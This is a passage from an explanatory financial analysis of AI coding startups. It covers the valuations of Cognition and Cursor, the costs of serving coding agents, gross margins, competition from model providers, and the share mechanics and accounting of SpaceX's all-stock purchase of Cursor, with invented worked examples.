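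The effect is smaller but still large when fast growth lasts only ten years. Under Peterson's reference assumptions, Cognition would be worth about $13 billion if its revenue were certain to grow 30% a year from $1.4 billion. With even odds of 10% or 50% growth, it would be worth about $27 billion, because its average revenue in year ten would be $42 billion instead of $19 billion. Even odds of no growth or 60% growth would raise the value to about $49 billion, still well short of $78 billion. Uncertainty can explain a good part of Cognition's price, but investors must also expect average growth above 30% or accept a lower return.

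Pastor and Veronesi's full model assumes that competition eventually removes a company's unusual profits, so it does not rely on growth lasting for ever. They applied it to the Nasdaq stock market at its peak on 10 March 2000, when share prices were 8.55 times the companies' book value, which is roughly their assets minus their debts. With no uncertainty about average profitability, one version of the model justified 4.87 times book value. Uncertainty of 3 percentage points raised that to 7.41, and 3.38 points raised it to the actual 8.55.

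They then checked whether that much uncertainty was believable. In their model, greater uncertainty makes share prices swing more, and uncertainty of 3.38 points implied yearly volatility of about 47%. Actual Nasdaq volatility was 41% to 47%, depending on the period, so they concluded that the peak prices could have been rational.

This check can't be done for Cognition because a private company has no daily share price. The model also worked least well for companies with heavy losses. Matching the prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline required an implausible amount of uncertainty, even with optimistic assumptions about their future profits. The model therefore provides weaker support for the valuations of startups that aren't yet profitable.

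### Can a few large winners pay for the losses?

Venture investors make a related argument about whole portfolios. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Seven fail, two return the original $10 million, and one returns $200 million. The fund turns $100 million into $220 million even though most of its investments fail. Pastor and Veronesi note that the fund manager Bill Miller made a similar defense of Amazon's share price in 1999, saying that being wrong would cost little and being right would pay a lot.

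The argument depends on the price paid. An investor who buys into a startup at a $50 million valuation can make 20 times their money if it reaches $1 billion. An investor who bought into Cognition at $78 billion would need it to reach $1.56 trillion for the same return, even without further dilution. Late investors therefore can't rely on a small chance of a very large return in the way that early ones can.

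To justify a $78 billion valuation, the probability that Cognition becomes a large success must be at least $78 billion divided by what the company would be worth today if that success were certain. This assumes Cognition is worth nothing if it fails.

| Year-ten revenue if Cognition succeeds | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 25% margin | 10% discount rate, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
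| $100 billion | impossible | 53% | 33% |
| $200 billion | 62% | 27% | 17% |
| $400 billion | 32% | 14% | 9% |

In the first column, Cognition would be worth only $64 billion even if $100 billion in revenue were certain. The 10% columns are probably fairer to its investors. Many investors demand 15% or more partly because startups often fail, so an analyst who also subtracts for failure would be counting the same risk twice.

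These odds are still demanding. Revenue of $200 billion a year would make Cognition nearly three times as large as Accenture, which takes in about $70 billion. An investor who expects a 25% margin and accepts a 10% return has to believe the chance of Cognition reaching that size is better than one in four. Someone could believe that if they think AI agents will take over much of the world's programming, but probably not if they expect several similar tools to compete on price.

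Customers' savings support the optimistic case. Cognition says that Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30%, a return of more than 20 times the cost. If that is typical, Cognition collects only a small part of the value it creates and has plenty of room to grow. But companies publicise their best results, and competition may let customers keep most of the savings.

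The portfolio argument also holds only if the winners gain enough to justify the price of the whole group. The latest known valuations of Cognition, Cursor, Lovable, Factory, Replit, CodeRabbit and Blacksmith add up to about $162 billion. To justify that total, whichever of them succeed, their combined revenue in year ten has to average about $250 billion across the possible futures in the reference case, or nearly $70 billion in the favourable one. Investing in all seven protects an investor from choosing the wrong company, but not from the market being too small or from Anthropic and OpenAI winning most of it.

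### Limits of the reverse calculation

A reverse calculation shows what must happen for a price to pay off, but not how likely that is or what investors believed. The same $78 billion fits both an investor who expects very high revenue at modest margins and one who expects much lower revenue and accepts a 10% return.

Wang and Chen propose measuring possible overpricing as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of the estimated fundamental value. For Cognition in December, the difference is zero if revenue grows 56% a year. If revenue grows 40% a year, the difference is about 1.07, which means the price is nearly three times the estimated fundamental value. The measure is only as reliable as the growth forecast, so Wang and Chen would also look for other signs of a bubble before drawing a conclusion.

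The calculation also leaves out benefits to the buyer's other businesses. Granda argues that SpaceX was paying for Cursor's coding model, its data on how programmers work and its access to customers, which could all improve SpaceX's own AI products. Cursor could therefore be worth more to SpaceX than Cursor's own cash flows would justify, but only if those benefits increased SpaceX's cash flows.

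Sales over the next year or two won't settle whether these prices are justified either. On the reference path for its December valuation, Cognition needs run-rate revenue of about $2.2 billion by December 2027. It would pass that figure by March 2027 if it grew as fast as it did between September and December. But the path then requires about $13 billion by the end of 2031 and $123 billion by the end of 2036.

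## Does the revenue last, and does it leave a profit?

In the reference case for Cognition and Cursor, each company eventually turns 25% of its revenue into cash. If salaries, marketing and other overheads took 35% of revenue, each would need a gross margin of about 60%, even before tax. The companies would also have to keep or replace their customers for more than ten years. Both conditions are in doubt, because AI developer tools cost far more to run than ordinary software and the main suppliers of AI models now sell competing tools.

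### From a customer's request to the model provider's fee

Ordinary software costs very little to run for one more user. Each request to an AI coding tool adds a cost, because a model has to process it on expensive chips. Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads.

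Hazel is an invented company that sells a coding tool. When a programmer asks the tool to fix a bug, it works through these steps:

1. Hazel's software gathers its instructions and the relevant code, 20,000 tokens in all, and sends them to the provider's model.
2. The model writes a reply of about 1,000 tokens, such as a request to open a file or run a test.
3. Hazel's software carries out the request on a rented computer and adds the reply and the result to the conversation, which grows by 5,000 tokens.
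4. The software sends the whole conversation to the model again, because the model keeps no memory between calls.
5. The cycle repeats until the fix works, which takes ten calls in this example.

The conversation is 65,000 tokens long at the last call, but the model has read 425,000 tokens in total. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, Hazel owes the provider about $1.43. Providers usually discount text that the model has recently read. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the fee falls to about 45 cents. The rented computer adds 5 cents, so the bug fix costs Hazel about 50 cents.

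The cost of a job rises faster than the number of calls it takes. With 100 calls instead of ten, the provider's fee would be about $11, or 24 times as much, because each call sends a longer conversation than the last. Companies can limit this by shortening old parts of the conversation or using a cheaper model for easy steps. But customers increasingly want agents that work alone for a long time, and those jobs need the most calls.

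### Heavy users on a fixed monthly price

Suppose Hazel charges $20 a month for unlimited use. Each user costs it $2 a month in payment fees and support, plus 50 cents per request.

| User | Requests per month | Cost to Hazel | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | $7 | $13 |
| Regular | 30 | $17 | $3 |
| Heavy | 300 | $152 | −$132 |

If Hazel has 700 light users, 250 regular ones and 50 heavy ones, it takes in $20,000 a month and spends $16,750 serving them, for a gross margin of 16%. The heavy users are 5% of customers but account for 45% of the cost. If 50 of the light users come to like the product more and become heavy users, revenue stays the same, but the cost rises to $24,000 and the gross margin falls to −20%.

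Hazel could stop these losses by limiting use or by charging heavy users for what they consume. But usage charges may not leave much profit. Kothari estimates that many coding companies resell model usage at a markup of around 20%, which gives them a gross margin of just under 17% on those sales, far below 60%.

### Estimates of Cursor's gross margin

Sacra put Cursor's gross margin at about −20% in its article on the SpaceX takeover. At that margin, annualised revenue of $4 billion would directly cost about $4.8 billion to serve, so Cursor would lose about $800 million a year before paying for salaries or marketing.

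Other accounts also describe losses, but they don't agree on the size or the dates. 鲍's profile on a Chinese financial news site, *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, describes Cursor's gross margins as persistently negative. An analyst quoted in a Fortune profile in March 2026 said that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business", which, taken literally, would be a margin of about −11%. But Sacra also wrote that Cursor had just begun to earn a gross profit by April. The −20% that Sacra gave in June may be an older figure, or the margin may have worsened again after April.

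An average margin can also hide large differences between customers. Businesses supplied about 65% of Cursor's revenue in June, if the reported split is right. If Cursor had a 10% gross margin on those sales and −20% overall, it would be spending about $1.76 to earn each dollar from individual programmers. It could then improve its overall margin quickly by charging individuals more, even if many of them left.

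To raise its gross margin from −20% to 60%, Cursor would have to cut the cost of delivering a dollar of revenue from $1.20 to 40 cents. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a two-thirds cut is possible, but Cursor has to make it while competing with its own suppliers.

### Competing with suppliers

Cursor and Anthropic once depended on each other. In Cursor's early days, its purchases made up about 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited by 鲍. Anthropic launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. 鲍 reports that Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product.

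Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra. That was about $500 million more than Cursor had then. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, had reached $1 billion in January. The new tools also changed what customers were buying. Cursor had become popular as an editor that helped programmers write code with AI, whereas Claude Code could carry out whole tasks from a text command.

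Digital Applied's *SpaceX Buys Cursor for $60B* (2026), a consultancy's account of the deal, reports that Cursor paid Anthropic's published prices for Claude, while Anthropic could supply its own tool, Claude Code, at cost. Suppose that 40% of the fee Hazel pays the provider for its heavy user covers computing and the rest is gross profit. The same 300 requests would then cost the provider about $71 a month through its own tool, compared with $152 for Hazel. At a price of $100 a month, the provider would make $29 and Hazel would lose $52.

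The provider's advantage is smaller when computing is scarce. If Anthropic has to turn away customers for lack of chips, a request it serves cheaply through Claude Code takes the place of one it could have sold at full price. Anthropic must also pay to train its models, while a company like Hazel contributes to that cost only through the fees it pays. But a provider can accept low profits on its own tool for a while to win customers, and a company that buys its models at full price may be unable to do the same.

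Suppliers can also cut off access. Anthropic did this to Windsurf during talks about the startup's sale, according to 鲍. Cursor's managers had that case in mind when Claude Code began to take their customers.

Independent companies can still grow while competing with their suppliers. Cognition's run-rate revenue nearly tripled between May and December 2026, when both Claude Code and Codex were well established. But revenue growth doesn't show how much Cognition spent on models to achieve it.

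### Cursor's share of the market

Cursor lost market share while its revenue was rising. Its share of business spending on AI coding tools fell from roughly 41% in June 2025 to about 26% in May 2026, according to card-spending data from Ramp that Digital Applied cites. Anthropic's share grew to about 50%.

Ramp's data come only from companies that use its corporate cards and expense software. They leave out programmers who pay for their own tools, and they may miss large contracts that customers pay by invoice. If Cursor sold more through such contracts than Anthropic did, its real share would be higher than 26%. Ramp's customers may also switch tools faster than a typical large company. The same gaps affected the figures in both years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages, although the mix of Ramp's customers can also change.

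The figures can be combined with Cursor's revenue to estimate how fast the whole market grew. Cursor's annualised revenue rose about eightfold between June 2025 and June 2026, from $500 million to $4 billion. If its share of the market fell as much as its share of Ramp's data, total spending must have grown more than twelvefold:

8 × (41 ÷ 26) = 12.6

If Cursor had kept its 41% share, its annualised revenue would have been about $6.3 billion in June. Demand was strong enough for Cursor to grow extremely fast while losing more than a third of its market share, which supports the optimists. But sceptics can point out that a company can't rely on market growth for long, because its revenue will fall if the market stops growing and its share keeps shrinking.

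### Do customers stay?

A company can lose market share because existing customers leave or because competitors win more of the new ones. Net revenue retention separates the two because it leaves out new customers and compares what last year's customers pay this year with what they paid last year. A figure above 100% means that increases in spending outweigh cancellations and cuts.

Retention usually differs between types of customers. An individual can cancel a monthly plan in minutes, while a large company may have a yearly contract and thousands of trained users. The next table uses invented figures to show how an overall retention rate can combine groups with very different rates.

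| Hazel's customers | Paid last year | Pay this year | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | $35 million | $14 million | 40% |
| Small firms | $20 million | $15 million | 75% |
| Large companies | $45 million | $54 million | 120% |
| All | $100 million | $83 million | 83% |

More than half of Hazel's original revenue comes from individuals and small firms, which are leaving or spending less, while its sales to large companies would grow by 20% a year without any new customers. An investor who saw only the 83% retention figure might miss that growth and conclude that Hazel's revenue was fragile. If the large companies kept increasing their spending and Hazel spent little on attracting individuals, its retention would improve each year.

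Very fast growth makes poor retention hard to see. Cursor's annualized revenue grew from $500 million in June 2025 to $4 billion a year later. If the June 2025 customers had all stayed and spent the same amount, they would have supplied one eighth of the later total. Losing half of their revenue would have reduced that total by only $250 million, or about 6%. Poor retention has a much larger effect when growth slows. A company with $4 billion in annual revenue and 50% retention has to find $2 billion of new revenue each year just to stay the same size.

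The public evidence about Cursor's retention is indirect. 鲍 reports that many developers said on social media that they were cancelling Cursor and moving to Claude Code. But people who cancel are more likely to post about it than people who renew, and Cursor's revenue kept rising. The Ramp data suggest either that Cursor's customers moved at least part of their spending elsewhere or that newer buyers preferred other tools, but they can't show which. A company may also keep a subscription but use it less, so counting cancellations would miss some of the lost revenue.

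Retention is valuable only if each sale leaves a profit. Suppose customers pay $1,200 a year and 20% of them leave each year, so the average customer stays for five years. At a gross margin of 20%, that customer brings in $1,200 of gross profit. If half of the customers left each year instead, the average stay would be two years and the gross profit $480. At a margin of −20%, the company would lose $1,200 on a customer who stays five years and $480 on one who stays two.

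### Can the tools become cheaper to run?

A coding company can replace some of the models it buys with its own. Cursor released its first Composer model around October 2025, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, told an urgent all-staff meeting that Cursor had to build its own models. Cognition also trains its own coding models.

In the month when Hazel had 100 heavy users, its customers made 44,000 requests and its gross margin was −20%. If its own model had handled half of those requests at a fifth of the provider's fee, the average cost of a request would have fallen from 50 cents to 32 cents. Hazel's gross margin would have risen to about 20%, with the same customers and prices.

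The improvement leaves out the cost of training the model. Companies usually count training as research spending, so it reduces their net profit but not their gross margin. If Cursor spent $1 billion a year on training, that would be a quarter of its June run rate. It would also have to keep spending, because customers can switch to a better model as soon as a competitor releases one.

Cursor reduced this cost by building Composer on Kimi, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi is open-weight, so anyone can download and adapt it. According to 鲍, Cursor says that more than 85% of the work in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was its own. Cursor engineer Lucas Garza said developers liked Composer for its low price and quick responses.

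Open-weight models also give coding companies an alternative if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws access, but they make the companies' own products easier to copy because anyone can use them. If Cursor could turn Kimi into a useful coding model within months, a new competitor or a large customer could too.

Lower prices for the models a startup buys would improve its margin even if it trained none of its own. Peterson's figures from Vercel imply that the average price of using OpenAI's models there fell by roughly 40% in a month. A 40% fall in Hazel's model fees would also raise its gross margin from −20% to about 20%.

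Customers may use the models more when prices fall. After a 40% price cut, Hazel's model costs would return to their old level if use grew by about 67%, and an agent that works for hours can easily use that much more. Garza himself described AI costs as rising and straining engineering teams' budgets. Competitors that buy the same models also get the same savings, so if one lowers its prices, the others may have to follow. Programmers' employers would then receive most of the benefit.

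### Contracts, usage data and demand for code

Cursor had more than 50,000 business clients in June 2026, and programmers at about two thirds of the 500 largest American companies used it, according to Digital Applied. If businesses paid Cursor $2.6 billion a year, the average client paid at most $52,000. A company that spends this much has usually checked the tool's security, agreed on terms for its data and trained its staff, which makes switching less convenient.

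Switching is still easier than with many kinds of business software. A company that replaces its accounting system has to move years of records, but its code stays in its own files whichever coding tool its programmers use. Cursor, as Granda notes, is a modified version of VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, so programmers have little to learn when they move between it and similar editors. A large company can also use several tools and shift its spending between them. Digital Applied, which sells advice on such choices, recommends that customers use at least two.

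Usage data may be a more lasting advantage. When a programmer accepts, changes or rejects a suggestion, the company learns which answers were useful and can train its next model on that. Cursor's business customers produce around 150 million lines of code a day with it, according to Digital Applied. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that recent versions of its Grok model had improved considerably after training on a lot of Cursor data, according to 鲍.

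Musk has an interest in presenting the purchase as a success, and Cursor's competitors collect similar data. Anthropic receives about half of the spending in Ramp's sample, so it may see more programming work than Cursor does. Business customers can also object to a supplier training models on their code. Digital Applied rates this as a high risk for Cursor's customers after the takeover and advises them to reread their contracts.

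Cheaper programming makes more software worth writing, and the growing demand for code helps all the companies. A business that could never afford a custom tool for its warehouse might now pay an agent to build one. But customers will keep paying only if they earn something from the extra software. Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argues that the AI boom ultimately needs paying customers outside the technology sector, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). If startups funded by the boom buy a large share of coding tools, a fall in startup funding would reduce the tool makers' sales.

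### Cursor under SpaceX

The takeover was supposed to solve Cursor's cost problem. When it closed on 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were cheaper to run and charge customers less for them. Cursor had already built Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI business and began offering it in July. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August.

However, Cursor's use of SpaceX's chips still costs SpaceX money. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings for its AI business in the third quarter alone, and it could otherwise lease the chips that serve Cursor's customers to companies such as Anthropic and Google. If SpaceX charged Cursor less than the market price, Cursor's margin would look better, but SpaceX as a whole would not earn more. The takeover saves money only if Cursor's new models need less computing for the same work, or if SpaceX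 has capacity that it couldn't otherwise use.

SpaceX's ownership also threatens one reason customers chose Cursor, its support for competing models. Granda called this support Cursor's strongest protection against competitors, because programmers could always pick whichever model worked best. In April 2026 he warned that SpaceX, as owner, would presumably push Cursor towards its own model, Grok, and might alienate users.

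Two weeks after SpaceX's takeover of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new ones before then. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken such terms before. It also had a commercial reason to withdraw, since its Codex product competes with Cursor.

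OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December. Its GPT-6 models remain available in the product under a new agreement with undisclosed financial terms, according to *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026). Customers still have a choice of models, so Granda's warning has not yet come true. But the dispute shows that Cursor's neutrality depends on its owner's competitors as well as on its owner. SpaceX had also renamed the product Grok Build two days before the reversal, so its name no longer suggests neutrality.

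SpaceX's accounts do not list Cursor's sales since August separately. At a run rate of $4 billion, Cursor would have brought in about $530 million in the last 48 days of the third quarter, when SpaceX owned it. According to Gerut's figures, SpaceX's total AI revenue rose by $5 billion from the second quarter, so Cursor would account for only about a tenth of the increase.

Morgan Stanley's analysts forecast that Cursor would bring SpaceX roughly $2.5 billion of revenue in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027 (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX’s $60 billion cursor bet could fuel AI growth*). If the 2026 figure covers only the period from mid-August, Cursor's run rate would have to average about $6.5 billion for the rest of the year. The 2027 figure is more than twice the roughly $5.5 billion that Cursor needs by mid-2027 on the reference path for its $60 billion price. Meeting the forecast would put Cursor's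 revenue almost three years ahead of that path. At a gross margin of −20%, however, Cursor would lose $2.6 billion on $13 billion of sales before overheads.

Musk's target is less useful for judging Cursor. He said in August that SpaceX was on course for annualised revenue of $100 billion by December, including Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). Even if Cursor reaches the $6 billion it forecast for the end of the year, it would supply only about 6% of that total, so SpaceX could hit or miss the target however well Cursor did. The new name may also make Cursor's progress harder to follow, because SpaceX's AI business already had a coding tool, Grok Build, and future customer numbers could combine the two.

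## How are these companies bought, and what do the sellers receive?

SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor in stock, with small sums of cash in place of fractional shares. Other buyers of AI startups have paid in cash or in the shares of private companies. Some have licensed a startup's technology and hired its leading staff instead of buying the company. The form of payment determines what the sellers own afterwards and how soon they can spend it.

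| Payment | What the sellers hold after closing | Who bears a later fall in the buyer's shares | How the sellers get cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Money | The buyer's owners | At closing |
| Listed shares | Shares with a daily market price | The sellers, along with the buyer's other owners | By selling on an exchange, once any restrictions end |
| Private shares | Shares with no daily price | The sellers, along with the buyer's other owners | Through a company-run share sale, a listing or another takeover |
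| Licence and hiring | Their old shares in a startup that now has a licence fee | Anyone whose new pay is in shares | When the startup pays out the fee |

Sellers may prefer shares if they expect the buyer to keep growing. In the United States, they can also often put off paying tax until they sell the shares. The main benefit for the buyer is keeping its cash. SpaceX made $18.4 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of September, less than the price of Cursor.

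### A fixed number of shares or a fixed dollar value

An all-stock deal can take months to close after it is signed, and the buyer's share price can change a lot in that time. The contract can fix the exchange ratio, which is the number of buyer shares given for each share of the acquired company. Or it can fix a dollar value and let the number of shares depend on the buyer's share price just before closing.

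Suppose a company called Maple agrees to buy a startup called Larch for $1 billion in shares. Maple has 90 million shares, which trade at $100 each when the companies sign the deal.

| Maple's share price at closing | Fixed ratio: value received | Fixed ratio: Larch owners' stake in Maple | Fixed value: value received | Fixed value: Larch owners' stake in Maple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500 million | 10% | $1 billion | 18% |
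| $100 | $1 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 10% |
| $150 | $1.5 billion | 10% | $1 billion | 7% |

If Maple's share price halves before closing, Larch's owners receive shares worth half as much under a fixed ratio. Under a fixed dollar value, they still receive $1 billion, but Maple has to issue 20 million shares instead of 10 million, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The fixed dollar value protects Larch's owners only until closing. If Maple's share price halves the next day, they lose half of what they received under either contract.

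Some contracts include a collar, which limits the number of shares the buyer issues. Maple could promise $1 billion of shares only while its price stayed above $80, so that it would never issue more than 12.5 million. If the price fell below $80, Larch's owners would bear any further fall.

Contracts with a fixed dollar value usually set the number of shares using an average price over several days, which limits the effect of one unusual day. Sellers can still gain or lose a little on closing day. If Maple's average price was $100 but its shares had fallen to $95 by the time Larch's owners received them, the payment would be worth $950 million instead of $1 billion.

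### From the April option to the June agreement

In April 2026, SpaceX, then still a private company, announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook (2026) noted that the announcement was 72 words long and left open whether the agreement was binding and whether other bidders could come forward. PitchBook expected the joint work to involve training a coding model on the computers of SpaceX's AI business, and described the $10 billion as a hedge.

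The $10 billion made the takeover easier for SpaceX to justify, because SpaceX would owe that sum if it didn't buy Cursor. Buying therefore cost only $50 billion more than not buying. If the joint work was equally valuable in both cases, SpaceX had reason to buy as long as it thought Cursor was worth more than $50 billion. Cursor could expect a payment of five times its reported annualised revenue even if the takeover fell through, provided the agreement was binding.

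SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June. It offered 555,555,555 shares at a fixed price of $135, or $75 billion in total, according to a notice from Marex, which ran the offer's British retail platform. Four days later, SpaceX signed the agreement to buy Cursor. Its shares rose about 5% to roughly $201 before the market opened that morning, according to Quiver Quantitative's *SpaceX to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor in $60 Billion Deal*. That implies a close of about $192 the day before, 42% above the offer price.

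At $192 a share, $60 billion would have bought about 312 million SpaceX shares. But the contract fixed the dollar value, so the final number of shares depended on the share price in August.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Shares that $60 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, 12 June | $135 | 444 million |
| 15 June | about $192 | 312 million |
| Peak, days after the listing | $211 | 284 million |
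| 4 August | about $105 | 571 million |
| Around 12 August | about $140 | 429 million |

Fortune (2026) reported that by 4 August SpaceX's shares had fallen roughly 50% from their peak. They fell another 7% in after-hours trading that evening, even though the company had announced second-quarter revenue above analysts' expectations.

The swings may have been so large partly because few shares were available to trade. SpaceX offered only about 4% of the company in June, and lock-ups stopped many other holders from selling. On 6 August, the first lock-up release freed more than 900 million shares, more than doubling the number available (Condon, 2026). *How SpaceX's most-feared trading day turned into a 6% rally* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors had dreaded that day, but the shares rose 6%. They kept rising over the following week. *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition* (Forrester,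 2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who described a price of $600 as 330% above the market, which implies a market price of about $140.

### How many shares did Cursor's owners receive?

The timing of the recovery helped SpaceX's existing owners. The contract used the average share price over the seven trading days before closing, weighted by the number of shares traded. The takeover closed on 14 August, so the average covered 5 to 13 August and included the rally. If it had closed a week earlier, the average would have been lower and SpaceX would have had to issue more shares, diluting its existing owners further.

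Nordqvist's (2026) *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* reports that owners of Cursor's ordinary and preferred shares received 389,289,254 SpaceX shares. The price was about twice Cursor's last valuation, so investors had no reason to use their liquidation preferences. Cursor's staff also held stock units (promises of shares) and options to buy shares. The units they had already earned became another 1.75 million SpaceX shares before tax. SpaceX replaced about 29.1 million unearned units and 44.4 million options with equivalent awards of its own. TMTPost's *SpaceX完成收购Cursor* reports the same numbers.

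Dividing $60 billion by 389 million gives $154 a share. SpaceX used a lower price, because the $60 billion also covers the staff awards. If these awards account for the whole difference, the price was between $129, if each option counted as a full share, and $143, if the options were worth nothing. The lower end is more likely, since most of the options probably date from when Cursor was worth far less and so cost little to exercise.

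At these prices, Cursor's shareholders received shares worth about $50 billion to $56 billion. Most of the rest went to staff, including about $4 billion in units that they would lose if they left before earning them. Those units give employees a reason to stay with SpaceX, but no one has yet received that $4 billion as payment for Cursor.

A fixed exchange ratio would have been much worse for the sellers. At June's price, about 312 million shares would have covered the whole purchase, including the staff awards, but they would have been worth only $40 billion to $45 billion at closing. Because the deal fixed the dollar value instead, Cursor's owners and staff avoided a loss of $15 billion to $20 billion, and SpaceX's existing owners gave up a larger stake to make up the difference.

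The dilution for SpaceX's owners was still small. Nordqvist calculates that the shares issued for Cursor's stock and earned units equaled about 3% of the 13.18 billion existing SpaceX shares. Someone who had owned 1% of SpaceX owned about 0.97% afterwards. The replacement awards will dilute owners a little further as staff earn their units and use their options.

Cursor's former shareholders received about 2.9% of SpaceX but only 0.6% of the votes, based on the number of shares of each class in October. Their Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk can decide most shareholder votes through his own shares.

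### What have those shares been worth since?

SpaceX's share price rose after the takeover closed. In the autumn Google listed it at $156.76, which made the 389 million shares worth about $61 billion, roughly 10% to 21% more than at closing. The stock jumped again on 20 October after SpaceX announced its third-quarter results, according to *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Every $10 change in the share price changes the value of the 389 million shares by about $3.9 billion.

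Cursor's former owners may not have been able to turn this gain into cash by December 2026. TMTPost reports that SpaceX issued the shares without a public offering. US securities rules generally prevent holders from reselling such shares on the open market for six months unless the company registers them for resale, so without registration the former owners would have to wait until mid-February 2027.

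The price Cursor's sellers can get also depends on how many SpaceX shares other people can sell. The second large lock-up release made another 319 million tradable about a week after the takeover closed, according to a market report reproduced by Autobound (2026). SpaceX issued about 70% as many shares for Cursor as it offered in its listing. If the owners of those Cursor deal shares all tried to sell at once, they would probably receive less than the quoted price.

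The sellers' wealth now depends little on Cursor. They exchanged all of it for about 3% of SpaceX, which launches rockets, runs a satellite network and leases out computing. If Cursor became worthless and SpaceX's market value fell by the full $60 billion, SpaceX's share price would drop by about 3%. The sellers would lose less than $2 billion of their $61 billion, and SpaceX's other shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss. But a failure in rockets or satellites could cost the sellers far more, however well Cursor did. According to SpaceX's October filing, the company is evaluating a possible combination with the carmaker Tesla, which would change what the sellers own again.

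### Goodwill

SpaceX paid more than 23 times the value of Cursor's net assets. At the end of January 2026, Cursor had $3.1 billion in assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and $550 million in liabilities, according to figures from SpaceX's prospectus that Nordqvist cites. Its net assets were about $2.6 billion.

After a takeover, the buyer's accountants list everything it acquired that they can value separately. The list includes things that may never have appeared in the seller's accounts, such as software it wrote itself, customer relationships and its brand. Goodwill is the part of the price left over after subtracting the fair value of these assets, net of liabilities. SpaceX expected to record most of Cursor's price as goodwill. If the accountants valued Cursor's software, customers and brand at $10 billion, for example, the calculation would be:

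$60 billion − $2.6 billion − $10 billion = $47.4 billion of goodwill

The purchase price in the buyer's accounts can differ from $60 billion. Under accounting rules, the buyer values the shares at their price on the day the deal closes instead of a seven-day average. It also records awards that staff earn by working after the takeover as future pay, not as part of the price.

Goodwill covers the skills of Cursor's team, the customers and products that Cursor doesn't have yet, and any improvement Cursor brings to SpaceX's Grok models. Accountants calculate it as a remainder, so it would also include any overpayment. They can't separate overpayment from the rest, so goodwill isn't evidence that SpaceX overpaid.

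Listed American companies keep goodwill in their accounts until they find that it has lost value. At least once a year, they check whether the part of the business that includes the goodwill is still worth its recorded value. If it is worth less, they write the goodwill down, which reduces reported profit but uses no cash. A large write-down would be good evidence that Cursor had not stayed worth its price.

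The absence of a write-down would be much weaker evidence. If SpaceX tests the goodwill from Cursor together with the rest of its AI business, growth in computing leases could offset a complete failure of the coding tool, and SpaceX might never have to write the goodwill down.

### Did Cursor really cost $60 billion?

If SpaceX's shares are overpriced, the company gave up less than $60 billion of real value for Cursor. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated in *SpaceX*, a note on the agreement to buy Cursor, that SpaceX was worth $62 a share, about a third of the market price in mid-June. At $62, the 389 million shares that Cursor's shareholders later received are worth $24 billion, or at most about $29 billion with the staff awards included.

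Morningstar considered the takeover "more or less value-neutral", because it expected Cursor to improve Grok and bring in revenue from business customers. It lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value only from $63 to $62 a share. SpaceX's high share price helps explain why a $60 billion purchase had so little effect. At June's market price, SpaceX needed about 312 million shares to pay for Cursor. If each share was worth only the $63 Morningstar had estimated, the purchase cost SpaceX's owners about $20 billion, and they would break even if Cursor added that much to SpaceX's value.

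Based on Morningstar's valuation of SpaceX, the fall in SpaceX's share price before closing made Cursor more expensive. The headline price stayed at $60 billion, but SpaceX had to hand over more shares, which raised the cost from about $20 billion to between $26 billion and $29 billion.

Morningstar's estimate averages several scenarios, and Cursor matters far more in some than in others. In Morningstar's best case, the takeover raises SpaceX's value from $154 to $169 a share, a gain of nearly $200 billion for the existing owners across 13 billion shares. Morningstar thought the market was already pricing SpaceX as if all its projects would succeed, including reusable Starship rockets and data centres in orbit.

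Most analysts are more optimistic. Google's page showed 28 buy recommendations among 35 analysts, with an average 12-month price target of $216. If SpaceX's shares had really been worth $216 in August, the company would have been paying with underpriced shares, and Cursor would have cost it more than $90 billion instead of the headline price.

Morgan Stanley's analysts argued that investors were undervaluing SpaceX's AI business and that Cursor could change their minds. As code becomes cheap to generate, they expect more of the profit to go to companies that own the data and the tools programmers use. They forecast that Cursor's ARR would reach $33 billion in 2030, roughly twice what the reference path for its $60 billion price requires by the end of that year. Their $600-a-share figure is an optimistic scenario, not a central forecast. Morgan Stanley was one of the banks that managed SpaceX's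 listing.

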